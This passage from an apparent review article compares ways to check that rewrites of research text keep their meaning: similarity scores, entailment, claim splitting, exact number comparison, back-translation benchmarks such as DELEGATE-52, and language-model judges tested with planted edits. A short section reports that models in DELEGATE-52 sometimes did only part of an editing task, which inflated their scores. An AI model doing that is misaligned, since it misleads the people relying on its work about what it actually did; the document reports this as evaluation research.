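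Some software for AI agents uses a cosine similarity threshold to decide whether a reworded instruction keeps its meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited one such check, which accepted any rewording that scored 0.60 or more. The check accepted all 56 edits that broke the meaning. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The scores were least useful for edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity.

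Frias allows that embeddings may carry some information about meaning. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by changing most of the words. In his test sets, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a full faithful restatement shared about 6%. A measure that responds mainly to wording will therefore rank the reversal higher. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best models told them apart fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a measure scores a random paraphrase above a random reversal, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

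A checker can't easily use that ability, because the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the texts shared. The test sets were also small, with ten pairs of each kind. The problem with shared words was already known in 2019, when PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs, showed that models failed on pairs with similar words but different meanings until they had trained on such pairs.

BERTScore, also from 2019, embeds each word in its context rather than the whole text. It pairs every word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. According to *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), this makes it more tolerant of paraphrase than ROUGE. In the PLABA evaluation it agreed with human judgments much better than word overlap did. But *MedMeta* (2026) used it to score medical conclusions that models drew from real studies and from versions with the findings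 negated. For each of the six model set-ups, the two average scores differed by at most 0.01, and for four of them the conclusions from negated evidence scored higher. BERTScore can therefore help rank rewriting systems over many texts, but it is weak evidence that a particular result survived. *MedMeta* graded conclusions with a language model instead.

### Entailment in both directions

Developers train entailment classifiers on sentence pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. For a new pair, the classifier returns a probability for each label. A low probability that the source entails the rewrite suggests that the rewrite added or contradicted something, and a low probability that the rewrite entails the source suggests an omission. A checker for paraphrases can use the lower of the two probabilities, since a paraphrase and its source must entail each other.

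For the polished sentence, the score from rewrite to source should be low, because "open-weight models" does not imply three of five. The score from source to rewrite is harder to predict. Strictly, a rise in three models does not entail a rise in open-weight models generally. But a classifier trained on everyday sentences, where "three dogs are running" entails "dogs are running", may well give it a high score. Dropping "about" would probably leave the scores high in both directions, since the difference seldom matters in everyday sentences.

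Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, compared entailment with similarity on 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, in French. Each sentence got one small edit that changed the law, such as "must" to "may", "before" to "after", or an amount multiplied by ten. Let $m(s,s)$ be a measure's score for a sentence paired with itself, $m(s,s')$ its score for the sentence and its edited version, and $m(s,u)$ its score for an unrelated sentence. The share of the measure's working range that the edit uses up is

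$$\frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}.$$

A share of 1 means that the altered sentence scores the same as an unrelated one, and a share of 0 means that it scores the same as an exact copy.

| Measure | Exact copy | Edited sentence | Unrelated sentence | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, lower of both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, edited to original | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
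| Entailment, original to edited | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Best embedding model (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

Embeddings and BERTScore detected the edits less well than counting words did. Only two-way entailment scored the edited sentences closer to unrelated text than to exact copies, and no measure handled every kind of edit well. On average across the 13 measures Baral tested, removing a negation moved the score a third of the way from exact copy to unrelated text, but swapping "insurer" and "insured" moved it only 3.5% of the way. That swap is like switching the treatment and control groups in a paper.

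Two-way entailment may score better on this test than it would on ordinary rewrites. Baral points out that the edits resemble the contrasts in the classifiers' training data, and that the test includes no faithful paraphrases, so it can't measure how often the method would wrongly reject one. The classifier also gave exact copies an average entailment probability of only 0.78, so a checker with a threshold of 0.9 would reject many unchanged sentences.

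Other tests gave mixed results. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for an entailment classifier on planted factual errors in radiology sentences, such as "left" for "right" or an added "no". The classifier may have done so well because radiology sentences are short and formulaic. Frias replaced the cosine check with a classifier, which scored 0.83 on one set of texts and 0.53, about chance, on another from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 items, so the interval around 0.53 is wide.

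Extra detail also causes false rejections. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short and long correct answers to the same question, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that also gives the year of *The Origin of Species*. The entailment score, averaged over both directions, was 0.29. This is a fault when comparing answers to a question, but it may be the right result when checking a polished paper, because a rewrite that adds a date makes a claim the original did not. Classifiers can also accept claims that the text doesn't support. One classifier in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) tended to accept that cold weather arrived, given only that a man "anticipated cold weather". A similar mistake in checking a paper would let a rewrite present an expected result as an observed one.

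### Scores that change when the meaning does not

Most of these tests plant an error and check whether the score falls. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, instead had GPT-4o edit summaries in seven ways that should keep them faithful, including paraphrasing, simplifying, swapping synonyms and replacing a statement with an equivalent negation (such as "the effect persisted" with "the effect did not disappear"). A sound measure should give about the same score before and after. The summaries covered science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers.

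Two of the six measures they tested were versions of SummaC (2022), which applies entailment classifiers to pairs of sentences. Three others were newer. AlignScore uses one model trained on several tasks, including entailment and question answering. UniEval uses a model's answers to questions about the summary, and MiniCheck is a small classifier that checks single sentences against a document. The sixth measure, BARTScore, uses the probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

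Most of these measures cannot read a whole long document at once. For each summary sentence $s_j$, Mujahid and colleagues therefore retrieved the $K$ most similar source sentences by cosine, added $w$ neighbouring sentences on each side to form passages $d_{j,k}^{(w)}$, and kept the best score that the measure $M$ gave:

$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} M\big(s_j, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\big).$$

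Each summary sentence gets its highest score against any source passage, and the summary's score is the average over its sentences. Both steps can hide changes in meaning. A claim needs only one supporting passage to score well, even if the limitations section restricts it, and one altered sentence among twenty hardly affects the average.

No measure was stable throughout. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but it did poorly on equivalent negations, especially in the legal summaries, and UniEval failed on them in all three fields. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries. AlignScore and one version of SummaC were the least reliable overall.

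The scores also have no common scale. With single sentences as evidence, MiniCheck averaged 0.17 on the unedited computer science texts and UniEval averaged 0.72. AlignScore's average for the same unedited legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when each retrieved sentence came with two neighbouring sentences on either side, so a threshold chosen for one setting would be wrong for the other.

This design tests only for false rejection, so a measure that gave every text the same score would pass. An entailment classifier, rather than a human reader, checked that the edited summaries kept their meaning, so some of the drops in score may have been correct.

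An earlier study, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), compared how harmless edits and real corrections affect metric scores. Correcting an inaccurate summary did not meaningfully improve its score on QuestEval, a question-based metric. Appending random sentences from the source to an inaccurate summary often raised metric scores at least as much as correcting it did.

### Splitting a text into claims, or into questions

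Claim-splitting measures look for the statement that changed. FActScore, from 2023, has a model split a text into short statements with one piece of information each, checks every statement against the evidence, and reports the share that the evidence supports. If the statements come from the rewrite, this check finds additions. To find omissions, the checker has to split the source instead and look for each statement in the rewrite.

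For the polished sentence, the result depends on whether the checker splits the rewrite or the source into claims. If it splits the rewrite, "Fine-tuning on D raised refusals in open-weight models" would probably pass, because the source reports that rise in three such models. If it splits the source, one claim is "the rise occurred in three of five open-weight models". Nothing in the rewrite supports that claim, so the checker should flag it. Even then, the source claim "The rise was about 8 points" would probably pass against "8 points" in the rewrite, so the checker would miss the dropped "about".

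Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." One existing tool extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" and lists the date and the exclusion separately. A checker then has to judge the population claim without the conditions that the sentence attached to it. If a tool cut both versions of the invented result down to "fine-tuning on D raised refusals on B", they would match and the checker would approve the rewrite.

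Newer methods are designed to keep the conditions. VeriScore leaves the modifiers inside each claim, and Claimify assesses whether the split claims follow from the text, make sense alone and cover its content. Liu and colleagues store each core claim with its qualifiers attached, and their checker marks which part is wrong. Using their method to compare the source with the polished sentence should show that the qualifier for the models is missing, and possibly that the one for the size of the rise has changed. The measured gain so far is small. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the method's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082 with its main model, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two older methods. Biographies also contain fewer hedges and intervals than results sections do.

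Models extract claims from research abstracts fairly accurately. In *Drift Inspector*, by Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026), three team members rated 136 extracted claims, and each judged between 90.5% and 97.8% of them good. The most common errors were unsupported details and background material presented as a contribution. But their tool maps trends across a field, and they instruct the model to leave out raw performance figures. A tool for checking rewrites needs those figures, so it would need different instructions and a separate test.

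Question-answering measures are an alternative to lists of claims. A model writes questions from one text, answers them from both, and compares the answers. "In how many models did refusals rise?" has the answer "three of five" in the source and no answer in the polished version, so the measure should flag the loss if the model writes that question. For "By how much?", the answers are "about 8 points" and "8 points". Most comparisons would treat these as the same and miss the dropped "about".

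Question-answering measures should do best on changed names, because names and quantities are natural answers to questions, while words like "may" and "about" rarely are. In an additional test, *PlainQAFact* (2025) replaced diseases, viruses and other terms in plain-language biomedical summaries with related ones. Its question-answering measure detected the swaps better than the other automatic measures it was compared with. Very short texts cause problems for these measures, however. *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction* (2023) found that an older one, QAFactEval, could not extract enough answers from a single sentence.

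Length affects nearly all of these measures. *Evaluating Document Simplification* (2024) warns that SummaC and QAFactEval are likely to favour short rewrites, because a text with fewer claims has fewer possible errors, and it adds versions of these measures that start from the source. In Baral's second test, on 297 simplified insurance clauses that law students had rated for legal meaning, the difference in length predicted the ratings better than any embedding, BERTScore or entailment measure (a correlation of 0.64, against 0.48 at best). But the same length measure changed by only 1% of its range on the edits that changed the law. Agreement with human ratings is therefore poor evidence that a measure can detect a small change.

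In *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on scientific summaries, using 50 documents from each of four collections. Expanding a summary without adding information lowered BERTScore and all the word-overlap scores. When the researchers appended unrelated sentences, FActScore fell as it should with Llama 3.3 70B as the checking model, but it failed the test with the smaller Prometheus 7B. The result of a claim-splitting measure such as FActScore therefore depends on the checking model as well as the method.

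Detecting a change in certainty requires comparing the two texts directly. Belem and colleagues decided against BERT estimators that score the certainty of each text separately. These estimators gave such uniformly high scores that they could hardly distinguish a moderately certain claim from a very certain one.

### What programs compare exactly

A simple program can compare some parts of two texts exactly. It extracts every number with its unit, puts equivalents such as "0.08" and "8%" into one form, and compares the two lists. It can do the same with mathematical symbols, citation keys and words such as "not". The result is the same on every run, and the program can print any missing item.

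A program that compares only digits finds no difference between the two versions of the polished sentence, because both contain 8, 95%, 2 and 14. One that also compares number words detects the loss of "three" and "five". With a list of approximating words, it also detects the loss of "about", and would detect Kaliutau's change from "roughly" to "exactly". This simple method detects both errors more reliably than any of the measures above, but only if its lists include the right words.

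Numbers need a rule for rounding. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, built a checker for papers that AI agents write from their own data. The agent supplies a few lines of code that recompute each number it types. If the code returns $r$ and the paper prints $v$ with $d$ decimals, the number passes only if

$$|r - v| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}.$$

For example, a printed 84.8 fails the check when the data give 81.8421. In the study, the check removed every planted error when it ran automatically at each edit. When the main writing model could choose whether to run it, as many errors remained as with no check.

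This rule would miss some changes if it were adapted to compare a rewrite with its source. Nguyen and Bagci's checker skips whole numbers below 10, which in papers are mostly counts and section numbers, so it would skip the 8 in the invented result. The rule is also meant for comparing a number with an unrounded value. If the source has "8" and the rewrite has "8.0", the difference is zero and the number passes, although "8.0" implies more precision.

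Exact comparison also produces false rejections. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of agents that writes papers, compared the text of each reference with the record it had fetched. It flagged nine references in which another agent had corrected only typography, such as the dashes in page ranges and an accent in a name, so the developers had to change the check.

A program can confirm that a cited work exists and that its title, authors and year are right. *ARIS* (2026) lists a third test, whether the cited work establishes the claim, which a look-up can't settle. The manuscript checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) similarly uses plain code to find citations and cross-references that point to nothing, but uses a language model to decide whether a number in the text contradicts the table it came from.

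Checking negation takes more than counting "not" and "no". *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a clinical summary with "no evidence of pneumonia" where the record has "treated for pneumonia". To find the conflict, the checker must first determine that both phrases refer to the same illness in the same patient. That requires interpreting the text, which is less certain than a plain comparison.

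Programs are weakest at detecting what a number or a word refers to. Nguyen and Bagci describe code that counts 14 series where the sentence means 12 distinct ones. The number passes because it matches its calculation. A program that checks only whether each number occurs somewhere in the source will also accept a correct figure attached to the wrong experiment. In the invented result, a rewriter could swap the two kinds of model: "In three of five closed models, fine-tuning on D raised refusals on benchmark B by about 8 points (95% interval 2 to 14); open-weight models were not tested." This version keeps every number, unit and word of the original, including the negation.

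## Can translating a rewrite back reveal what was lost?

Translating a rewrite back can sometimes reveal what was lost. It should work best for details that no one could guess, such as "three of five", and worst for routine hedges, which a model can put back even when the rewrite dropped them.

In back-translation, a rewriter converts the source into a new form, such as another language or a lay summary. A model then converts the rewrite back into the source's form without seeing the source, and a checker compares this reconstruction with the source. If the source gives a 95% interval and the reconstruction doesn't, one of the two conversions dropped it.

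Translating back needs no reference answer, because the result can be compared with the source. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) uses this method to test how well models translate English into 29 languages. Grading a Kinyarwanda translation directly would require a human translation for comparison or a judge at least as good at Kinyarwanda as the model being tested. Once the text is translated back, the judge only has to compare two English texts. In the same way, the author of an English abstract can check a Japanese version without reading Japanese, and mathematicians can check a formal statement by having a model put it back into words.

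A person or program still has to compare the two texts. Back-translation makes the comparison easier by putting them in the same form, but it can go wrong in all the ways described in the previous section.

### Ten round trips through 52 kinds of document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) presents the largest test of this kind, DELEGATE-52, which measures how much models damage working documents. It covers 52 professional domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files. Each of its 310 test cases has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 5 to 10 pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair asks for an edit and the other asks the model to undo it. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one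 file in date order.

Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so the model can't look at the original while undoing the edit. Let $s$ be the document, $M$ the model, and $x^{\rightarrow}$ and $x^{\leftarrow}$ the two instructions. The edited document $t$ and the reconstruction $\hat{s}$ are

$$t = M(s; x^{\rightarrow}), \qquad \hat{s} = M(t; x^{\leftarrow}).$$

The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, each starting from the previous reconstruction. If $\hat{s}_n$ is the document after $n$ round trips, the reconstruction score after $k$ interactions is

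$$\text{RS@}k(s) = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where $\text{sim}$ is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a total loss. A different program computes $\text{sim}$ for each domain. It parses both documents into their parts and compares the parts. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not lower it at all.

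The table gives the scores of seven of the 19 models as percentages. The last column gives the share of runs with at least one critical failure, which is a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
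| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 53.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The top three models lost an average of 25 points over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues describe the 25-point loss as corruption of 25% of document content, but it is strictly a drop in a weighted score, and one wrong quantity can lower that score by more than its share of the text.

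Sudden drops, called critical failures, accounted for at least 80% of the loss in every model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors are probably harder to spot because nothing is visibly missing.

Python code was the only domain in which most models scored 98% or more after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it essentially without loss. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on code and highly structured files than on ordinary prose.

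Models did worse on longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens but at 59.9% on documents of 10,000. The four GPT models tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code scored an average of 6 points lower than they did without the tools, though GPT-5.4 lost only 3. The tasks required understanding the text, so a short program could not do them, and the models often rewrote files themselves instead of using code.

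*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft Research's May 2026 response to discussion of its paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps. It adds that the tool set-up was simple and that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying their own work. These caveats don't change the scores, but they limit what the scores can predict about a well-designed product.

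The scores are also becoming outdated. The version of GPT-4o in the table had a final score of 14.7%, while the version of GPT-5.4, which is sixteen months newer, scored 71.5%, so newer models probably do better still. But two later benchmarks that don't use round trips suggest that long editing jobs remain difficult. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents did substantially worse on tasks that required keeping track of a document over many steps. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Word documents, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits.

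The scores after two interactions are the most relevant to someone checking a single rewrite. At that point, the top three models had lost between 3 and 6 points. However, Laban and colleagues left out requests such as "improve the writing style", because such an edit has many acceptable results and no unique way to undo it. DELEGATE-52 therefore provides little evidence about how often polishing changes a claim.

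The researchers tested whether generic measures could replace their parsers for comparing the original text with its reconstruction, using 9,851 reconstructions. Some were so short that any measure would detect a problem, so they also analyzed only those within 20% of the original's length. On this harder set, GPT-5.4's ratings of how well meaning was preserved had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the parsers' scores, which corresponds to about 22% of the variance. ROUGE reached about 0.40 and BERTScore 0.28. The paper's claim that generic measures capture at most 25% of the variance holds only for this set, since GPT-5.4's correlation across all the reconstructions was 0.63, or about 40% of the variance.

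A low correlation does not prove that the model judge was wrong whenever it differed from a parser, because the parsers' weights are themselves a choice. But the model judges and the embeddings both tended to give high scores to badly damaged documents. Anyone checking a research paper has to rely on measures like these, because no one has a parser for a discussion section.

### Round trips as a way to paraphrase

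Some people use round-trip translation to produce a rewrite rather than check one. They translate an English text into another language and back, and use the result as a paraphrase. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, tested this on 200 passages that two language models had written in ten genres. They used Google Translate and three small language models to send the passages through Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese, singly or in pairs, ten times.

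They scored the results with xCOMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations. Even the best combination of translator and route scored only 0.646 after ten passes, although a measure that mostly reflects fluency stayed high for all three language models. The loss followed three patterns:

- GPT-4o mini did all its damage in the first pass, and its score then stayed flat (0.639 after one pass and 0.640 after ten on one route).
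- Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano kept drifting, and by the tenth pass they had lost 5–10% and 8–19% of their first-pass scores.
- Google Translate settled after about five passes on a wording that it then reproduced almost exactly.

On one route, Google Translate's score stopped changing at 0.235, so the text was coming back intact on every pass while remaining far from the source. If a rewrite comes back unchanged from a round trip, that shows only that its wording is stable. A checker has to compare the result with the original source to find out whether meaning was lost.

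Kopanov and Atanasova conclude that writers should avoid the method for academic, legal, medical and technical text. Their inspection of 54 passages shows that their average scores are weak support for this. xCOMET gave 0.012 to a news passage that had come back almost word for word, because it counted formatting marks and names as critical errors. It gave the same score to a version in which "underestimate" had become "overestimate". Its scores for legal text were too high. Ten of the thirteen legal passages that scored above 0.72 contained changes with legal consequences.

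The individual changes are more convincing evidence. In one contract clause that scored 0.817, "affiliates" became "subsidiaries", which covers fewer companies. A film or book "ostensibly set in 1888" came back as "clearly" set then. The returned English is fluent and nothing marks these changes, so a writer who accepts it may not notice them. The 54 passages were chosen to cover a range of scores, so they can't show how often such changes happen, and larger models may make fewer of them.

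### How the return trip can hide an error

Suppose the discussion section of the invented study on refusals contains the sentence "Fine-tuning on D may also raise refusals in closed models." One model rewrites it for a newsletter, and another turns the newsletter version back into the style of a research paper. Either model could keep or drop the hedge "may."

| Newsletter version | Sentence that comes back | Result of the comparison |
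|---|---|---|
| "Training on D might make closed models refuse more too." | "Fine-tuning on D may also raise refusals in closed models." | Correct approval |
| "Training on D makes closed models refuse more too." | "Fine-tuning on D also raises refusals in closed models." | Correct rejection |
| "Training on D might make closed models refuse more too." | "Fine-tuning on D also raises refusals in closed models." | False rejection |
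| "Training on D makes closed models refuse more too." | "Fine-tuning on D may also raise refusals in closed models." | False approval |

In the false approval, the rewriter dropped the hedge and the return model restored it by guessing. The return model could do this without seeing the source because authors usually hedge such claims and it was writing in their style. The reconstruction matches the source perfectly, but newsletter readers get an unhedged claim that the authors never made.

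In the false rejection, the newsletter version is fine and the return model introduced the error. The correct rejection produces the same returned sentence, so a checker that sees only the source and the returned sentence can't tell the two cases apart. Laban and colleagues call this "round-trip opacity". The remedy is to treat a mismatch as a reason to check the rewrite itself. Checking a newsletter takes a few seconds, but checking a Japanese rewrite requires someone who reads Japanese.

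Some made-up rates show how much this could matter. Suppose a text has 100 hedges and the rewriter drops 10. The return model restores half of those 10 by guessing and drops a tenth of the 90 that survived. The reconstruction then lacks 14 hedges, of which nine are false alarms and five are real losses. The other five real losses go unnoticed because the return model restored them.

If $r$ is the chance that the return model restores a lost commitment, even a perfect comparison with the original can find at most a share $1 - r$ of the losses. $r$ should be high for stock phrases, including hedges like "may", and close to zero for details like "three of five", which the return model cannot infer from the rewrite. Unfortunately, rewriters often change hedges.

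Two errors can also cancel. A rewriter might turn "about 8 points" into "about 8 percent", and a return model that treats the two as interchangeable might write "points" again because that is the usual wording in papers on refusal rates. Laban and colleagues assume that cancellation is very unlikely because models' outputs are partly random and their errors don't systematically undo each other. That seems reasonable for a wrong entry in a ledger, but less so for habitual phrasing, since models can make the same error repeatedly. Kopanov and Atanasova inspected four language-model round trips of one legal clause, and the word "officers" was missing from a list of protected people in all four.

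Laban and colleagues also report that low scores matched real damage when they inspected the documents. This is good evidence that their parsers don't often raise false alarms. It doesn't rule out errors that the return step repaired, because those documents would have high scores.

A model can also get a perfect reconstruction score by returning the document unchanged. To see how often models avoided the work, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. Models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but in 16.7% they attempted only part, which probably made the edit easier to undo. Avoiding the work inflates scores on the benchmark, which tests editing skill, but it doesn't undermine a check of meaning, because unchanged text keeps its meaning.

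Some evidence suggests that models conceal fewer errors than one might fear. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) translated texts through chains of four languages and back to English. In a separate test, they used idioms, ambiguous words and confusing syntax to provoke the method's classic failures. They report that, when instructed to translate faithfully, models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over. The models also ranked in much the same order as on the main test.

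This supports using round trips to compare translators. So does an earlier finding, cited by Burkert and colleagues, that round-trip quality correlates with human ratings of the one-way translation. The evidence is weaker for using round trips to check a particular sentence. The return model can copy an awkward phrase from the intermediate text, but nothing in that text shows that a "may" is missing. The ranking could also stay the same if every model's round trip hid the same kind of error.

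A reconstruction made from a summary will never match the full source, so a checker should apply the looser standard for summaries. The reconstruction must follow from the source and contain the commitments that the summary's readers need.

### Keeping the return translator blind

If the model translating the rewrite back has access to the source, it can copy the missing "may" from there, and the comparison won't show that the rewrite dropped it. The back-translation therefore needs a new session with no chat history and no notes from the rewriter. Asking the same chat to "translate that back" doesn't work because the source is still in the conversation.

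A model may also know the source from its training and reproduce a well-known abstract from memory, including any qualifiers the rewrite dropped. The risk is lower for an unpublished draft than for a famous paper. Skorobogat and colleagues assembled new texts for their benchmark to reduce this risk, and Burkert and colleagues keep their test items private.

The wording of the return request matters too. In the newsletter example, the model may add a hedge because it was asked for the style of a research paper. It would be better to ask the model to keep the rewrite's degree of certainty and add nothing. That should lower $r$, but not to zero, since a similar instruction only partly worked on the rewriters that Belem and colleagues tested.

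The return model's family matters because related models may share tendencies. If a family tends to drop hedges in newsletters and add them in research papers, using it in both directions will hide the loss. A model from another family may not have both tendencies, although it has probably learned the same conventions of academic writing. DELEGATE-52 and Kopanov and Atanasova's study each used one system for both directions, so neither shows how much changing families would help.

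Translating the rewrite back several times, preferably with models from different families, can expose some of the details the models guessed. A hedge that is in the rewrite should appear in nearly every reconstruction. If "may" appears in only some of them, the rewrite might not contain it, and the sentence is worth rereading.

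## How reliable is a model asked whether two texts mean the same?

Back-translation ends with a comparison of two texts, usually made by a language model when there are many rewrites to check. Model judges are fairly good at finding one changed word in an otherwise identical passage. They miss the same change far more often when the rest of the passage is also reworded, as it usually is. A short checklist prevents most of these misses, but nobody yet knows how many faithful rewrites it would also reject.

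### Setting up a judge

The simplest judge is a model whose prompt contains two texts and a question about them. In *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for correcting factual errors in long answers, the judge reads a reference statement and a candidate, gives a short reason, and answers yes or no to whether they are equivalent. The prompt includes five worked examples. In one, "She bought a red car yesterday" loses the word "red", and the correct answer is no. Examples like this show the judge how strictly to treat lost details, which the question alone leaves unclear.

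A judge can also answer with a score from 1 to 5, which gives more information than yes or no. But someone has to decide which scores count as a failure, and the same cut-off can be strict for one judge and lenient for another. Questions that compare the texts, such as which is more certain, need "neither" as an option. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges choosing the better of two answers often pick a winner even when their own average scores show little difference in quality.

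Whether two texts are equivalent does not depend on their order, so if swapping them changes the model's verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Belem and colleagues therefore asked their judge about every pair in both orders. A summary only has to follow from its source, so the prompt must also identify the source.

*perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewords text while trying to keep its meaning. Its developers had Llama 3.3 70B judge 313 pairs of texts three times each, and they took two useful precautions. They included some edits that deliberately changed the content, and the judge's average rate of "same meaning" verdicts was 0.15 for these, against 0.67 for the service's intended edits. They also measured how much text each edit changed (edit distance), because a judge that approves near-copies has not shown that it can recognise a paraphrase.

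### Eighty planted edits

Kaliutau tested judges with planted edits, which are deliberate changes to a text's meaning. Every altered passage should fail, so each approval is a false approval.

He took 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words from a public collection of model-written texts and changed one commitment in each. Forty edits changed the modality (whether something may, will or must be so), 29 changed a frequency or quantifier, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and 11 changed the precision. The judges saw each edit in three conditions:

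- In the bare condition, the passage was identical to the source except for the planted edit.
- In the rewrite condition, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, reworded all the other sentences but copied the edited one word for word.
- In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same rewrites but had a longer instruction.

The basic instruction was to assess whether each candidate preserved the meaning of the source. With the checklist, the judge had to check every factual claim, causal claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope, and statement of possibility or necessity. It also had to treat a rewrite as unacceptable if the certainty changed, even if the gist matched.

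Each call also included two controls, shuffled with the altered passage. One was the source with only its heading changed, which the judge should accept. The other was an explicit denial of the source, which the judge should reject. Four models judged every passage once in each condition, at temperature 0. The table shows how many altered passages each judge approved.

| Judge | Bare edit | Same edit in a rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist | Rise after rewriting (points) | Fall with checklist (points) |
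|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 | 34.2 |

The totals differ because 36 of the 960 calls produced no usable answer. The last two columns therefore use only passages that a judge assessed in both conditions. If $n_{10}$ is the number of passages approved only in the rewrite condition, $n_{01}$ the number approved only in the other condition, and $n_{\text{pair}}$ the number assessed in both, the difference is

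$$\Delta = \frac{n_{10} - n_{01}}{n_{\text{pair}}}.$$

DeepSeek wrongly approved 42 of 70 edited passages only after they were rewritten. No judge approved a bare edit but rejected the same edit in a rewrite, so DeepSeek's false approval rate rose by 60 percentage points. All eight differences were statistically significant, and the missing answers could not have reversed any of them. However, five of the eight comparisons fell short of the standards for completeness or controls that Kaliutau had set in advance, mostly because of the missing answers.

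GLM's results are the most informative. It rejected every edit that was the only difference between two passages, so it could recognise changes of this kind, but it approved 18 of the same edits when they appeared in rewrites. Typically, only about a fifth of a rewrite's wording outside the edited sentence matched the source, so GLM had to find the edit among many harmless differences and decide that it mattered.

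Judges sometimes find the change and still approve the passage, as DeepSeek did with the change from "often" to "always" described earlier. It rejected the bare edit for altering the quantifier but approved the rewrite, with the explanation that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift does not alter overall meaning". When given the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite and cited the change in frequency.

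To look for similar cases, Kaliutau searched the judges' explanations of their false approvals for both the original word and its replacement. Both appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 explanations, 8 of DeepSeek's 60, 5 of GLM's 18 and none of Gemma's 61. The search is crude, since an explanation can use the words for another purpose, and the judges had to keep each explanation under 35 words. Still, anyone using a judge should read its explanations as well as its verdicts, because some describe the change that the judge wrongly approved.

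### What the planted edits leave open

Gemma was told to retain every proposition and qualification, but a reviewer who could not see the verdicts read 24 of the rewrites and found that 20 may contain a change of meaning besides the planted one. These extra changes gave the judges more reasons to reject the rewrites, so they probably don't explain why false approvals rose. They do affect the checklist result, because a judge may have rejected a rewrite for one of the extra changes and missed the planted one.

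In a few cases the new wording may have softened the planted edit. One rewrite followed "always" with an explicit exception, which makes approving it easier to defend. The reviewer thought the planted change was clear in 22 of the 24 cases.

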